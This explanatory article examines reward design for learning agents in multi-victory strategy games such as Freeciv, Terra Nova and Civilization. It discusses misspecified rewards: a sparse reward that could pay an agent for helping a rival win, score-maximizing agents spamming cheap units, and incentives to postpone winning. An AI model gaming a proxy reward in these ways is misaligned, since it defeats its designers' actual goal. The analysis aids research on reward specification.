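# Multiple victory conditions in multi-agent strategy games and the problem of reward design

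## What are multiple victory conditions, and how does reward-based training work?

Civilization and its open-source relative Freeciv are 4X games, strategy games in which each player explores a map, expands across it, exploits its resources and, if necessary, exterminates rivals. A victory condition is a rule that ends the game and names a winner, and these games have several at once. One player may win by capturing every rival capital, another by reaching a distant star or collecting enough votes. Researchers use such games to train and test artificial agents, often by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. Having several victory conditions makes it hard to design a reward that an agent can learn from and that still corresponds to winning.

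Late in a game, a Freeciv player with a dozen productive cities, a lead in technology and one well-armed neighbour must decide how to use the cities' production. The player could build an army. Freeciv's table of units lists a tank at 80 points of production, a howitzer at 70 and a bomber at 120, so ten tanks, six howitzers and four bombers would take 1,700 points. The player could also build a spaceship. According to *Spaceship launch*, a player's checklist on the Freeciv forum, this requires a large one-off project called the Apollo Program, then 3 modules, 16 components and 21 structural parts, then eight turns of flight. If the server allows cultural victory, the same cities could build up culture instead. Each plan is sensible, but dividing production between an army and a spaceship and finishing only half of each probably isn't.

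### The rules in three games

*CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) connects learning agents to Freeciv and lists three routes to victory. *Terra Nova* (McInroe, 2025) is a new six-player game for learning agents that closely follows Civilization V and has four routes to victory. Civilization VI has six, described in full in the player-written Civilization Wiki. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) uses Civilization VI to test LLM agents, in which a large language model makes the decisions.

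| Route | CivRealm | Terra Nova | Civilization VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Conquer all other civilizations | Sack every rival's capital by bringing its health to zero in a war | Control the original capital of every civilization |
| Science | Be first to launch a spacecraft for Alpha Centauri | Build three boosters, an engine, a cockpit and a stasis chamber | Launch a satellite, land on the Moon, settle Mars; with the Gathering Storm expansion, also send a ship 50 light years |
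| Culture | None | Produce more tourism than the cumulative culture of each rival, taken singly | Attract more visiting tourists than any one rival has domestic tourists |
| Diplomacy | None | Win 12 votes for World Leader at the World Congress | Earn 20 Diplomatic Victory points (Gathering Storm only) |
| Religion | None | None | Hold a majority of cities in every surviving civilization for one's religion |
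| Score | Have the highest score at the turn limit | None | Have the highest score when the turn counter runs out |

The score route is a fallback: it decides the game only if nobody has won by other means.

CivRealm describes the first player to launch a spaceship as the winner, but under the rules in Freeciv's *The Space Race*, the ship must arrive. The difference matters because a rival who launches later with more propulsion can arrive first. The ship is also lost if an enemy captures its owner's capital during the flight, so even a player taking this peaceful route needs soldiers to defend it. The available victory conditions depend on server settings. According to Longturn's *Server Options*, the variant Freeciv21 always allows conquest, enables the space race and a shared victory for allied survivors by default, and leaves cultural victory optional.

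In Terra Nova, the science victory has fixed requirements: the Apollo Program, five named technologies from Rocketry to Nanotechnology, six shuttle parts and a connected aluminium mine. The target for a culture victory rises as rivals spend on culture. The target also depends on rivals' culture in Civilization VI, where a civilization has one domestic tourist for every 100 points of culture it has ever produced. With the expansions installed, attracting one visiting tourist from a rival takes 200 points of tourism sent there, multiplied by the number of civilizations in the game, or 1,600 points in an eight-player game. A rival with 20,000 culture has 200 domestic tourists, so exceeding that number in an eight-player game takes more than 320,000 points of tourism across all rivals.

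Terra Nova's World Congress first meets once a player has met all the others and researched the Printing Press, and it meets every 30 turns after that. Players vote through delegates, which they gain from particular wonders and social policies or from alliances with city-states, the small neutral cities on the map.

Designers also change these rules. According to the Civilization Wiki, a cultural victory in the original Civilization V required completing five social policy trees and then a building project. The Brave New World expansion replaced that requirement with influence through tourism, and Terra Nova follows this later version.

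### What one route's investments are worth to another

Terra Nova's *Scoring and How to Win*, part of the game's documentation, lists production costs that show the trade-off unusually clearly. A barracks, an armory and a military academy cost 50, 106 and 200 production, the same as a library, a university and a public school respectively. The military buildings together give new units 45 points of experience and the schools multiply a city's science, but neither group provides the other's benefit. The city could also spend 200 production on a museum, which yields culture and holds two works of art. The Forbidden Palace costs 333 and provides two delegates to the World Congress and a little contentment at home.

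Players must make similar choices in research. Before studying Engineering, a Terra Nova player must know seven earlier technologies, including Archery, Mathematics and Construction, and turns spent on one branch of the technology tree can't be spent on another. McInroe concludes that investing in a science victory gives no direct progress towards a cultural or diplomatic one, and calls the victory conditions mutually exclusive.

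Food, production and gold serve every route to victory, and some later investments serve two. In Civilization VI, researching Computers doubles a player's tourism (the bonus falls to 25% in Gathering Storm), and a player pursuing a religious victory can complete it by razing cities that resist conversion. The routes therefore seem to overlap for much of the game and diverge late. Spending is still exclusive, because a city that builds tanks this turn cannot also build a museum. Andrews and colleagues note that Civilization VI can run past 300 turns, with early decisions narrowing the later options.

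A player can lose through any of the victory conditions, since the game ends when any rival completes one. The instructions for the CivBench agents recommended checking progress on all six victory types every 20 turns. The agents lost 20 of 23 games. Every defeat was visible at least 20 turns ahead to an agent that checked, but in eight of those games the agent did not check during the last 20 turns. All three wins were science victories, though three wins are too few to say much about which victory type the agents prefer.

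### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly takes an action from its current state (the position), receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025), a paper on automated theorem proving, gives the standard definition of a policy as a mapping from each state to the probabilities of the available actions. In a large game the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

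The agent's aim is the return, the sum of its rewards from now on. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so that

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. At γ = 1 nothing shrinks, and a large reward far away can outweigh many mediocre ones close by. Below 1, distance costs something, and in these games the distances are enormous. Qi and colleagues count each action as a time step, including the action of ending the turn. Suppose a game lasts 300 turns with 50 actions in each, or 15,000 steps. With γ = 0.99 a victory at the end has, at the start, a weight of about 10⁻⁶⁵. With γ = 0.9999 the weight is about 0.22. A discount factor that works well in a short game can make winning vanish from the opening of a long one.

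The value function, written V^π(s), is the return the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows policy π. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) emphasizes that the current policy determines the value, so a position has no value until one specifies how play will continue.

Everything rests on the reward. As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts it, the reward function in effect defines the task. A terminal reward arrives only when the game ends, for example 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Intermediate rewards arrive during play for apparent progress. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) combines the two in a simpler kind of strategy game:

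reward = 10z + 0.3h + 0.2b + 0.6a + 0.5u

Here z is +1 for a win and −1 for any other declared ending. The other letters count actions during the game: h for harvesting, b for ordering bases or barracks, a for attacks on enemy positions (minus attacks on one's own), and u for ordering combat units. The paper notes that these extra terms may not rank policies in the same order as win rate does. For example, without discounting or the other terms, an agent that orders 10 combat units and wins collects 10 + 5 = 15, while one that orders 60 and loses collects −10 + 30 = 20.

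Extra rewards help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. In Terra Nova, improving a tile brings an immediate benefit, a building may take 20 turns to bring one, and a city's site may take hundreds. If the only reward came at the end of the game, training would have to divide the credit for it among all of these actions. Qi and colleagues describe a subtler problem in CivRealm, which delivers rewards only at the end of a turn. An agent may therefore learn to favour the action that ends the turn over the actions that earned the reward.

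*Playing a Strategy Game with Knowledge-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave its Freeciv agent an undiscounted reward of −1 per turn, whichever route to victory it took, with the aim of winning in as few turns as possible. A win on turn 250 returns −250, whether by conquest or spacecraft. Under this reward alone, a defeat on turn 100 would score higher, at −100. The experiment grouped the game's positions into 185 clusters to make learning feasible. More recently, *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) trained Freeciv agents on end-of-game, scoreboard and replay-based rewards side by side.

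An agent also needs opponents. In self-play, it trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. CivRealm allows this by letting several agents join one game, alongside Freeciv's built-in computer players. Self-play is best supported in two-player zero-sum games, where the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the total can vary, so all players may gain or all may lose. Qi and colleagues classify CivRealm as general-sum because its players may form alliances.

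### When the worth of a position depends on the plan

Qi and colleagues list CivRealm's diverse victory conditions among the obstacles to training agents in the game. They claim that the evaluation of an agent's state depends on the strategy it has chosen, and that this complicates reinforcement learning.

Suppose the Freeciv player from the beginning follows a policy of building a spaceship behind a solid garrison, and wins six games in ten from that position. A policy of conquest might win only two in ten, because the player has not yet built most of the army. With a reward of 1 for a win and no discounting, the same position is worth 0.6 under the spaceship policy and 0.2 under conquest. If the player had built tanks instead of laboratories, the values could easily have been reversed. These numbers are invented, but the definition of V^π does make a position's value depend on the policy.

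Value depends on policy in every reinforcement learning problem, including chess. Against fixed opponents, each position still has a well-defined best achievable value, whatever the agent is planning, so the difficulty lies in learning that value rather than defining it. A chess player who changes plans usually keeps most of what made the position good, but a player who switches from science to conquest may find that much of the earlier investment no longer counts. A value estimate learned from one kind of game can therefore be badly wrong about the other. Qi and colleagues offer this as a diagnosis, but none of their experiments varies the number of victory conditions, so how much it slows training in CivRealm is unknown.

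### Games with one way to win

The best-known successes of game-playing agents came in games with a single victory condition. McInroe compares Terra Nova with other demanding test environments and counts four distinct ways to win in Terra Nova, but one each in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy. CivRealm also lists those three games as lacking multiple victory conditions.

These games still allow varied strategies. A StarCraft II player can attack early or build an economy first, but both plans end in destroying the opponent's buildings. Dota 2 teams fight over many things on the map, but the game ends when one team's central structure falls. In Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation among seven powers, players form and break alliances, but victory depends on how many supply centres a player controls. An intermediate reward in any of these games can still mislead an agent, but it is always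 meant to approximate progress towards the same victory condition. In Terra Nova, a reward for captured cities and a reward for tourism encourage progress towards different victory conditions.

4X games differ from StarCraft II and Dota 2 in too many ways for the comparison to show that the number of victory conditions makes them hard for learning agents. StarCraft II and Dota 2 have two opposing sides, while Terra Nova has six independent players. A StarCraft II game between humans typically ends within 30 minutes, while a Civilization game takes hours or days. Qi and colleagues estimate that the number of joint actions available to a CivRealm player grows from about 10⁴ on an early turn to at least 10¹⁶⁶ in a developed empire. Their agents made little progress in the full game, and any of these differences could be part of the reason.

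## Can one reward number express "win by any route"?

One reward number can express "win by any route" for a single learner facing fixed opponents. The learner receives a reward of 1 when the game ends in its victory, by whatever route, and 0 in every other case, with no discounting. Each game's return is then either 1 or 0, so a policy's expected return equals its chance of winning. Ranking policies by expected return therefore ranks all of them by win rate, including the poor ones.

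Opponents are "fixed" if their rule for choosing moves stays the same throughout training, though they may still react to what the learner does. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that a learner can treat the other players as part of its environment if they are fixed, but not if they are also learning. If they are learning, a policy that wins 60% of its games against today's opponents may win 30% against next week's, so there is no single win rate for the expected return to equal.

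Hidden information is less of a problem. An agent that can't see the whole state can act on its belief, which is the probability it gives to each possible state. Garrido-Merchán restates a classic theorem that the agent loses nothing by doing so. This matters in Terra Nova, where players can work out which technologies rivals have unlocked but can't see which rival unlocked each one.

Discounting changes the goal because it penalises delay and so favours quicker routes to victory. Suppose that a conquest policy wins half its games, all around turn 150, and a science policy wins 60%, all around turn 300. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, conquest is worth 0.111 and science 0.029. With 0.999, they are worth 0.430 and 0.444. With any factor below about 0.9988, conquest is worth more even though it wins less often.

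### Terra Nova's sparse reward

McInroe proposes a sparse reward for researchers who want to test whether agents can win Terra Nova, as opposed to playing it well by general standards:

R_sparse(xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁) = 1 if ζ(xₜ₊₁) ≠ "no victory", and 0 otherwise

Here xₜ is the state before a move, aₜ is the move and xₜ₊₁ is the state after it. The function ζ (zeta) takes a state and returns a type of victory, or "no victory", but not the winner.

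Terra Nova's six players move one after another, and each receives a reward for the state that follows its own move. The formula rewards the right player if winners always complete their victories on their own moves. For example, a player who finishes the last shuttle part ends the game and receives the reward of 1. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the winner is the player who just moved. If the World Congress elected one player during another's move, the reward would go to the wrong player.

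The formula fails more seriously if a researcher trains one learner and treats the five rivals as part of its environment. The learner's next state is then the state after all five rivals have moved. If one of them has won by then, the formula gives the learner a reward of 1 for losing. Suppose the learner wins 30% of games, rivals win 60%, and the other 10% reach the turn limit without a winner. The learner's expected reward is 0.9, and it could raise this to 1 by helping a rival win every game.

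The repair is to add a function ω (omega) that returns the winning player, or nobody, and to give each player i its own reward:

Rᵢ = 1 if ω(xₜ₊₁) = i, and 0 otherwise

Every player should receive this reward when the game ends, whoever made the last move. If the game reaches the turn limit, everyone receives 0. Shared wins, draws and second places need further rules, which depend on how far the players can cooperate.

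### What keeping options open is worth

The win reward has a useful structure. Write p_k(π) for the chance that policy π wins by route k. The first victory ends the game, so a player can't win the same game by two routes. (If one move completes two victory conditions at once, a convention can assign the win to one of them.) The chances therefore add up:

chance of winning under π = p₁(π) + p₂(π) + p₃(π) + …

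Now let M_k be the highest chance of winning by route k that any policy can reach. Then

largest M_k ≤ best achievable chance of winning ≤ M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + …

The lower bound holds because the policy that achieves the largest M_k wins at least that often. The upper bound holds because no policy can win by route k with a probability above M_k, so its total chance of winning can't exceed the sum of the M_k, or 1. The value of keeping options open is the difference between the best achievable chance of winning and the largest M_k. With four routes, the best policy can win at most four times as often as the best specialist.

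Suppose a player meets one of two types of rival, each equally likely. Conquest beats the first type with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.1, perhaps because the second type keeps a large army. Science beats the first type with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.6. The player can commit to a route at once or scout first. Scouting reveals the rival's type but lowers every chance of winning by 0.05.

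| Policy | Wins by conquest | Wins by science | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest at once | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Science at once | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Toss a coin between the two | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.375 |
| Scout, then choose the better route | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.60 |

A player who commits at once wins with probability at most 0.40. A player who scouts first wins with probability 0.65 against the first type of opponent and 0.55 against the second, which averages 0.60. This average lies between the bounds of 0.40 and 0.75, and keeping options open raises the probability of winning by 0.20. Scouting would still be better than committing at once if its penalty were anything below 0.25.

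The scouting policy wins less often by conquest than the conquest specialist and less often by science than the science specialist, so an evaluation based on either route alone would rank it second. But it wins 50% more games overall than the better specialist, so the terminal reward ranks it first without any bonus for scouting or flexibility.

If the player acts on the scout's report, scouting beats immediate conquest as long as the report is right more than about 64% of the time. At 85%, the chance of winning is 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.05, or about 0.52. A policy that ignores what the scout saw does worse than one that never scouts, so the agent needs some form of memory to use the report.

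### Why a correct reward can still teach little

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish between reward's role in defining a task and its role in supplying the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn to do it. The terminal reward defines the task perfectly but is poorly suited to helping an agent learn it.

The terminal reward is a single win-or-loss signal for thousands of actions, and it carries at most one bit of information. For a player who wins one game in six, the average in a six-player game, it carries about 0.65 bits. The agent has to play a great many games before the effect of one good library or one badly placed city stands out from the effects of everything else.

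The trouble is worse for a route that the agent has never completed. Common training methods make the actions from better-than-average games more likely. If every game in a batch returns 0, none is better than average, and the agent has nothing to learn from. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) studies this problem in agents that search for information. It calls a group of attempts "outcome-flat" if they all have the same outcome, and reports that bonuses for partial progress still produce updates in such groups.

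Terra Nova's science victory requires a total of twelve projects, technologies and shuttle parts. Suppose, for illustration, that an untrained agent completes each one in a tenth of its games, independently of the others. It would complete all twelve once in 10¹² games. At a million games a day, the first success would take about 2,700 years. Until then, the science route contributes nothing to the agent's reward, and the agent has no evidence that science can win. If the agent sometimes wins another way by chance, training will reinforce that route instead.

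Two experiments outside 4X games suggest how much the teaching role matters. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained teams whose basic reward came only when every member had finished its assigned task. An extra reward for finishing one's own task was crucial for learning optimal policies. Abel and colleagues used a small grid with a goal square, a fire square and a floor on which the agent slips 35% of the time. They compared the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, with one that an algorithm had computed from a list of acceptable policies. The agent found an acceptable policy quickly with the computed reward, but ended slightly short of a perfect match with the usual one. The comparison favors the computed reward because the algorithm needed to know the good policies in advance, and nobody has such a list for Civilization.

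### Is one number enough for every goal?

Researchers disagree about whether a single number could express every goal, including "win by any route". Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the related but bolder proposal that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. The paper maintains that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

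Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that intelligent agents often have several conflicting objectives that a single number can't represent properly. A weighted sum can miss some of the best compromises between objectives, whatever the weights, and it can't represent strict priorities. They also argued that an agent which sees only the total has little information to help it adapt if its goals later change. But they granted that an agent playing a board game such as Go may have a single, clearly defined objective. The same seems true of a 4X game if all victories count equally, but their objections apply to players who care about how they win.

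#### Goals that combine the routes

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) has the most directly applicable result. It considers an agent with several rewards and a rule for ranking policies by them, and shows that a single reward can produce the same ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. If each route has its own reward, 1 for a win by that route and 0 otherwise, then "win by any route" ranks policies by the sum of these rewards with every weight equal to 1, so it meets this condition. The ranking of a player who values a science victory twice as highly as a conquest also meets it, with weights of 2 and 1.

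Apart from degenerate cases, no single reward gives the right ranking for three other reasonable goals. A designer might want an agent whose weakest route is as strong as possible, one that reaches a 20% chance of winning by as many routes as it can, or one with the highest chance of conquest among agents that win by science at least 10% of the time. The scouting example shows why this is true of the first goal. Judged by their weakest route, immediate conquest and immediate science both score 0, while tossing a coin between them scores 0.175. Under a weighted sum, a coin toss between two equally good policies is exactly as good as either, so no choice of weights can reproduce this ranking.

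Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly. They show that a weaker requirement, that the reward make one chosen policy optimal, can always be met if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They prefer the stricter requirement because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. This reasoning applies to 4X games too.

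They also prove that, with ordinary discount factors, no reward can in general turn an existing goal into a risk-averse version of itself, contrary to what Silver and colleagues claimed. This is not a problem for the win reward, because when a game can only return 0 or 1, being cautious about the outcome is the same as maximising the chance of a 1.

Another result concerns instructions about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start" or "never let a science victory become impossible". For any one known environment, some ordinary reward expresses such an instruction, but no single reward expresses it in every environment. A designer would have to work out which positions still allow a science victory, and repeat that work whenever the rules changed. A reward for winning by any route doesn't require this work, because under it keeping options open is valuable exactly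 to the extent that it helps the agent win.

#### Which preferences a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the dispute from the side of preferences. They proved that a reward computed from the latest step alone can express a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are standard in decision theory:

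- Completeness: any two prospects can be compared, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, adding the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor specific to that step.

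A preference for the higher chance of winning satisfies all five. Chances of winning are ordinary numbers that average correctly in lotteries, so the preference meets the first four. For the fifth, the factor is 1 for every move that leaves the game running and 0 for the move that ends it, since nothing afterwards can change the result. Bowling and colleagues let the factor vary from step to step, so their theorem covers games that end. The last step must show who won, which Terra Nova's sparse formula omits. Only the designer needs to see this, because the theorem allows the designer to observe more than the agent does.

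Small changes to the goal can break the continuity axiom. For example, a player breaks it by wanting to win as often as possible and preferring faster wins only when two policies win equally often. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a practical example of such priorities, in which reaching a goal comes first and saving time second. It also extends an older theorem about preferences without continuity to step-by-step decisions. The reward becomes a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order of priority.

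A designer could instead subtract a small penalty per turn. Suppose the conquest policy wins 50% of its games and the science policy wins 60%, and their games last 150 and 300 turns whatever the result. With a penalty of 0.001 per turn, conquest scores 0.35 and science 0.30, which is the wrong order. Reducing the penalty to 0.0001 corrects the order, with scores of 0.485 and 0.57. Any penalty, however small, will still misrank some pair of policies whose win rates are close enough, but an error that small may not matter much.

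Abel and colleagues had already found goals that no reward of the usual kind can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may choose any direction as long as it keeps to it. The alternatives in this goal are whole policies, such as always going north or always going east. A reward can still express "win by conquest or science", because those alternatives are ways for a game to end and the reward can mark each ending.

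The scouting example contains a goal of the second sort. Suppose a designer wants a steady computer opponent, one that pursues either conquest against both types of rival or science against both. After scouting, conquest against both wins with probability 0.35 and science against both with probability 0.30, which add up to 0.65. Choosing the better route against each type wins with probability 0.60 and choosing the worse one with probability 0.05, which also add up to 0.65. The two sums would match under any reward, because each pair of policies contains every combination of route and rival type once. No reward can therefore rank both steady policies above both switching ones. The designer's preference violates what Bowling and colleagues call independence.

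Goals that a reward can't express don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested in very small environments. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

#### Later replies

More recent work mostly asks which goals need something richer than a single reward number, instead of trying to settle whether the reward hypothesis is true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single number forces every pair of goals to be comparable, and urges researchers to consider other ways of describing goals. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) deals with rewards learned from the pooled preferences of several people. If those preferences form a cycle, with A preferred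 to B, B to C, and C to A, no single number can fit them. That could happen if a panel of players voted on which kind of victory is the most impressive, but not if the panel agreed that every win counts the same.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) comes closest to addressing the question of "A or B or C". It describes work from 2020 that treats goals as elements of a Boolean algebra, which a designer can join with "and", "or" and "not". Ordinary rewards fit into this algebra under a few minor assumptions. But Abel and Ho warn that combining goals is different from combining the behaviour that suits each one. In their example, averaging a rat's two plans for collecting cheese doesn't produce a good plan for collecting all of it. The same holds for the player with two rival types. Tossing a coin between the conquest specialist and the science specialist wins 0.375 of the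 games, while a policy made for the combined goal scouts first and wins 0.60.

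## Why do in-game scores mislead a learning agent?

A reward for winning gives an agent almost no information until the game ends. Freeciv and Civilization also keep a score for every player, a running total of population, technologies, wonders and similar quantities. This score changes throughout the game, so it is the obvious substitute, but it can mislead an agent in two ways. It may measure something other than progress towards victory, so even an agent that maximises it perfectly may not win. Actions that raise the score at first may also lower it later, in which case a short-sighted agent won't even finish with a high score.

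### How Freeciv computes the score

Qi and colleagues evaluate play in CivRealm with 16 measures that the Freeciv engine provides. Fifteen cover separate aspects of play: population, economics, production, cities, known technologies, military units, wonders, research speed, land area, settled area, gold, and units built, killed, lost and used. The sixteenth is an aggregate score, which combines population, technologies, wonders, units built and killed, culture and the spaceship. The weights are in Freeciv's source code:

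score = citizens + 2 × technologies + 5 × wonders + (units built)/10 + (units killed)/3 + culture/50 + spaceship

Wonders are large one-off projects such as the Apollo Program. The spaceship term stays at zero until the ship arrives, then adds 100 points for every 10,000 people on board, multiplied by the ship's chance of success. The score also used to count happy citizens, which human players exploited long before there were learning agents. A comment in the code explains that the developers stopped counting them because players could manipulate the number too easily at the end of a turn.

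The formula puts a price on everything a player might do next:

| Event | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Learn a technology | +2 |
| Complete a wonder | +5 |
| Build ten tanks, six howitzers and four bombers | +2 |
| Destroy 30 enemy units | +10 |
| Capture a city with 12 citizens and two wonders | up to +22 |
| Build every part of a spaceship | 0 |
| Produce Settlers, who found new cities (classic rules) | −1 until they found one |

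Conquest earns many points because the formula counts the wonders in every city a player owns, whoever built them. The victim also loses the points that the conqueror gains. A player heading for space earns points for technologies and for the Apollo Program, but none for the ship itself, which is the last and most decisive step. Building ten cheap units therefore adds more to the score than building the final part of a spaceship.

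The score also counts a bomber and the most primitive foot soldier equally, as one unit built, so the unit that takes the least production to build earns the most points for the production used. In the Freeciv forum thread *The score in the Nations tab*, Arbogast couldn't work out why the computer players had such large scores. Another player listed the score's terms and guessed that the points came from units built and killed.

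The score formula has no term for production, research speed or the number of cities, although CivRealm reports all three separately. It also omits ordinary buildings, so a library raises the score mainly through the technologies it eventually helps to research. The score mostly measures what an empire has accumulated, but a learning agent also needs a measure of how fast the empire can grow.

The score is the right measure for one route to victory, because the team with the highest total score wins if a Freeciv game stops at the turn limit. A code revision by Marko Lindqvist (2023) keeps both this rule and the spaceship term. An agent that maximises its final score is therefore training for the score victory, and it will lose to any rival that completes another victory condition first.

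### What fixed weights favour

Any fixed set of weights sets how much one kind of progress is worth relative to another, and these relative values differ between games. In Stack Exchange's *How is the score calculated in Civilization 5*, a player measured the score's components near the start of a game. A wonder added 40 points and a technology 4, while units and gold added nothing. A new city added about 19: 10 for the city, 3 for its first citizen and 6 for its land.

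If one player has two more wonders than a rival, the rival has twelve more technologies, and they are otherwise equal, Civilization V's score weights put the first player ahead by 80 points to 48. Freeciv's weights put the rival ahead by 24 to 10. The games have different rules, so their weights needn't agree, but neither set depends on which victory a player is pursuing. Two wonders might barely matter to a player about to capture the last rival capital, and twelve technologies might be most of what a player needs to build a spaceship.

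Terra Nova's default reward has the same weakness. According to its designer, McInroe, it rewards playing well, for example by increasing the population of cities and building wonders, but does not track progress towards any particular victory. McInroe says an agent that maximises it "might not satisfy any of the game's victory conditions", and compares it to rewarding a chess player for developing pieces and finding tactics rather than only for the result.

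A reward of this kind can even discourage winning, because victory ends the game and the rewards stop. Suppose an agent averages 2 points of reward per turn in a game that can last 300 turns, with no bonus for victory. If it wins on turn 200, it collects 400 points. If it could win then but keeps playing to the turn limit, it collects 600. A victory bonus would have to exceed 200 points to make winning on turn 200 the better choice. Discounting would shrink the later rewards and weaken the incentive to wait, but it would also make the agent less patient about everything else.

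Human players who compete for high scores deliberately put off winning, even though they understand the victory conditions. A guide to Civilization III, CivFanatics' *Maximizing Your Score*, warns players to avoid an accidental cultural victory by keeping their total culture below 100,000. The guide's usual method is to sell most temples fairly early and most libraries and universities later. CivFanatics also recommends conquering most of the world quickly, then leaving one or more weak rivals alive to keep the game going. The final score depends on an average over the whole game, so early growth counts for more.

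### What CivRealm's agent learned

Qi and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on the full Freeciv game for more than 2 million steps, using a neural network based on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent. The agent's average final score rose during training, mainly because it concentrated on producing units. The researchers call this approach myopic. Founding more cities would be a better long-term strategy because it leads to exponential growth in technology and the economy. But founding cities reduces the population at first, which lowers the score.

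An invented example shows how rewarding changes in score can teach an agent not to expand, even when expansion would eventually raise its score. Under Freeciv's classic rules, a city gives up one citizen to produce Settlers. Suppose the Settlers found a city of one citizen five turns later, and the new city gains another citizen every ten turns until it has nine. The score drops by 1 point, recovers, and ends up 8 points higher. Suppose also that the agent's reward is the change in score, that it takes 20 actions per turn, and that the discount factor is 0.99 per action. A point gained five turns from now is then worth 0.37, and a point gained fifteen turns from now is worth 0.05. Founding the city is worth about −0.6 in total, so the agent learns not to do it. It can instead gain 1 point by building ten units that need little production, and it receives that point as soon as they are finished.

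Founding the new city in this example does raise the final score, but the agent gives too little weight to future rewards to do it. A more far-sighted agent with the same reward would found the city, although it might still build too few spaceship parts. The CivRealm result is therefore evidence of short-sightedness, but it provides little evidence about whether a high score leads to victory.

The training set-up may have made the problem worse. Qi and colleagues set each episode at 125 steps. Every action counts as a step, so 125 steps might cover only ten turns for a player with a dozen things to manage. If training episodes ended there, a new city had little time to make up for the resources used to build it. They attribute the behaviour to the limits of reinforcement learning methods. But they did not train a second agent on the full game with a different reward, so the experiment can't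 separate the effect of the score from those of the algorithm and the time horizon.

Results on smaller tasks suggest that the difficulty comes from the long time horizon. The same type of agent learned to arrange a city's workers to speed up a wonder, succeeding about 90% of the time. It generally did well when rewards were immediate and the task needed little planning, and badly when rewards were sparse and delayed.

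Qi and colleagues also tested two LLM agents in 50 full games each. BaseLang assigns a separate language model to each unit, and Mastaba adds an adviser with a view of the whole nation. Mastaba developed faster and reached higher scores. But Freeciv sends pirates to attack a player whose score passes a certain threshold, so Mastaba's higher scores led to earlier invasions, and BaseLang survived longer in some games.

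### Do players with high scores win?

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide the best data on this question. Their Civilization V benchmark, *CivBench*, has the same name as a separate Civilization VI benchmark by Andrews and colleagues. Each game has eight players. In the games with language models, the rule-based computer player from a popular Civilization V modification controls two or four of them entirely. Language models set strategy for the others, but the same computer player moves their units.

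The researchers ran 307 games with seven language models. They added 50 games with a deliberately weak player that chose technologies and policies at random, and 194 games between rule-based players. They used all 551 games to train estimators, which predict each player's chance of winning from the state of the game on a given turn. One estimator uses only the player's share of the total score. The others use up to 23 features of the position, and most also use the turn number.

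Two statistics summarise how well an estimator does. The first, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that the estimator gives a higher chance of victory to a random turn from an eventual winner than to a random turn from a player who didn't win. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The second, log loss, also measures whether the probabilities are realistic. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the estimator gave to what happened, averaged over all predictions. If a player wins after the estimator gave them a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69, compared with 2.30 if it gave them 10%. Giving all eight players a one-in-eight chance on every turn produces an average loss of 0.377.

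| Estimator | Information used | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | None | 0.500 | 0.377 |
| Score | Share of the total score | 0.825 | 0.291 |
| Logistic regression | 23 features | 0.841 | 0.280 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 23 features and the turn | 0.856 | 0.270 |
| AttentionMLP (neural network) | 23 features of every player and the turn | 0.865 | 0.260 |

In this table, the score reduces log loss by about three quarters as much as the best estimator does. But when Chen and colleagues separated the games by type of victory, the score remained accurate only for domination, the game's name for conquest. It predicted the winners of science, culture and diplomatic victories poorly. According to Chen and colleagues, Civilization players had already noticed that the winners of such games often don't lead on score.

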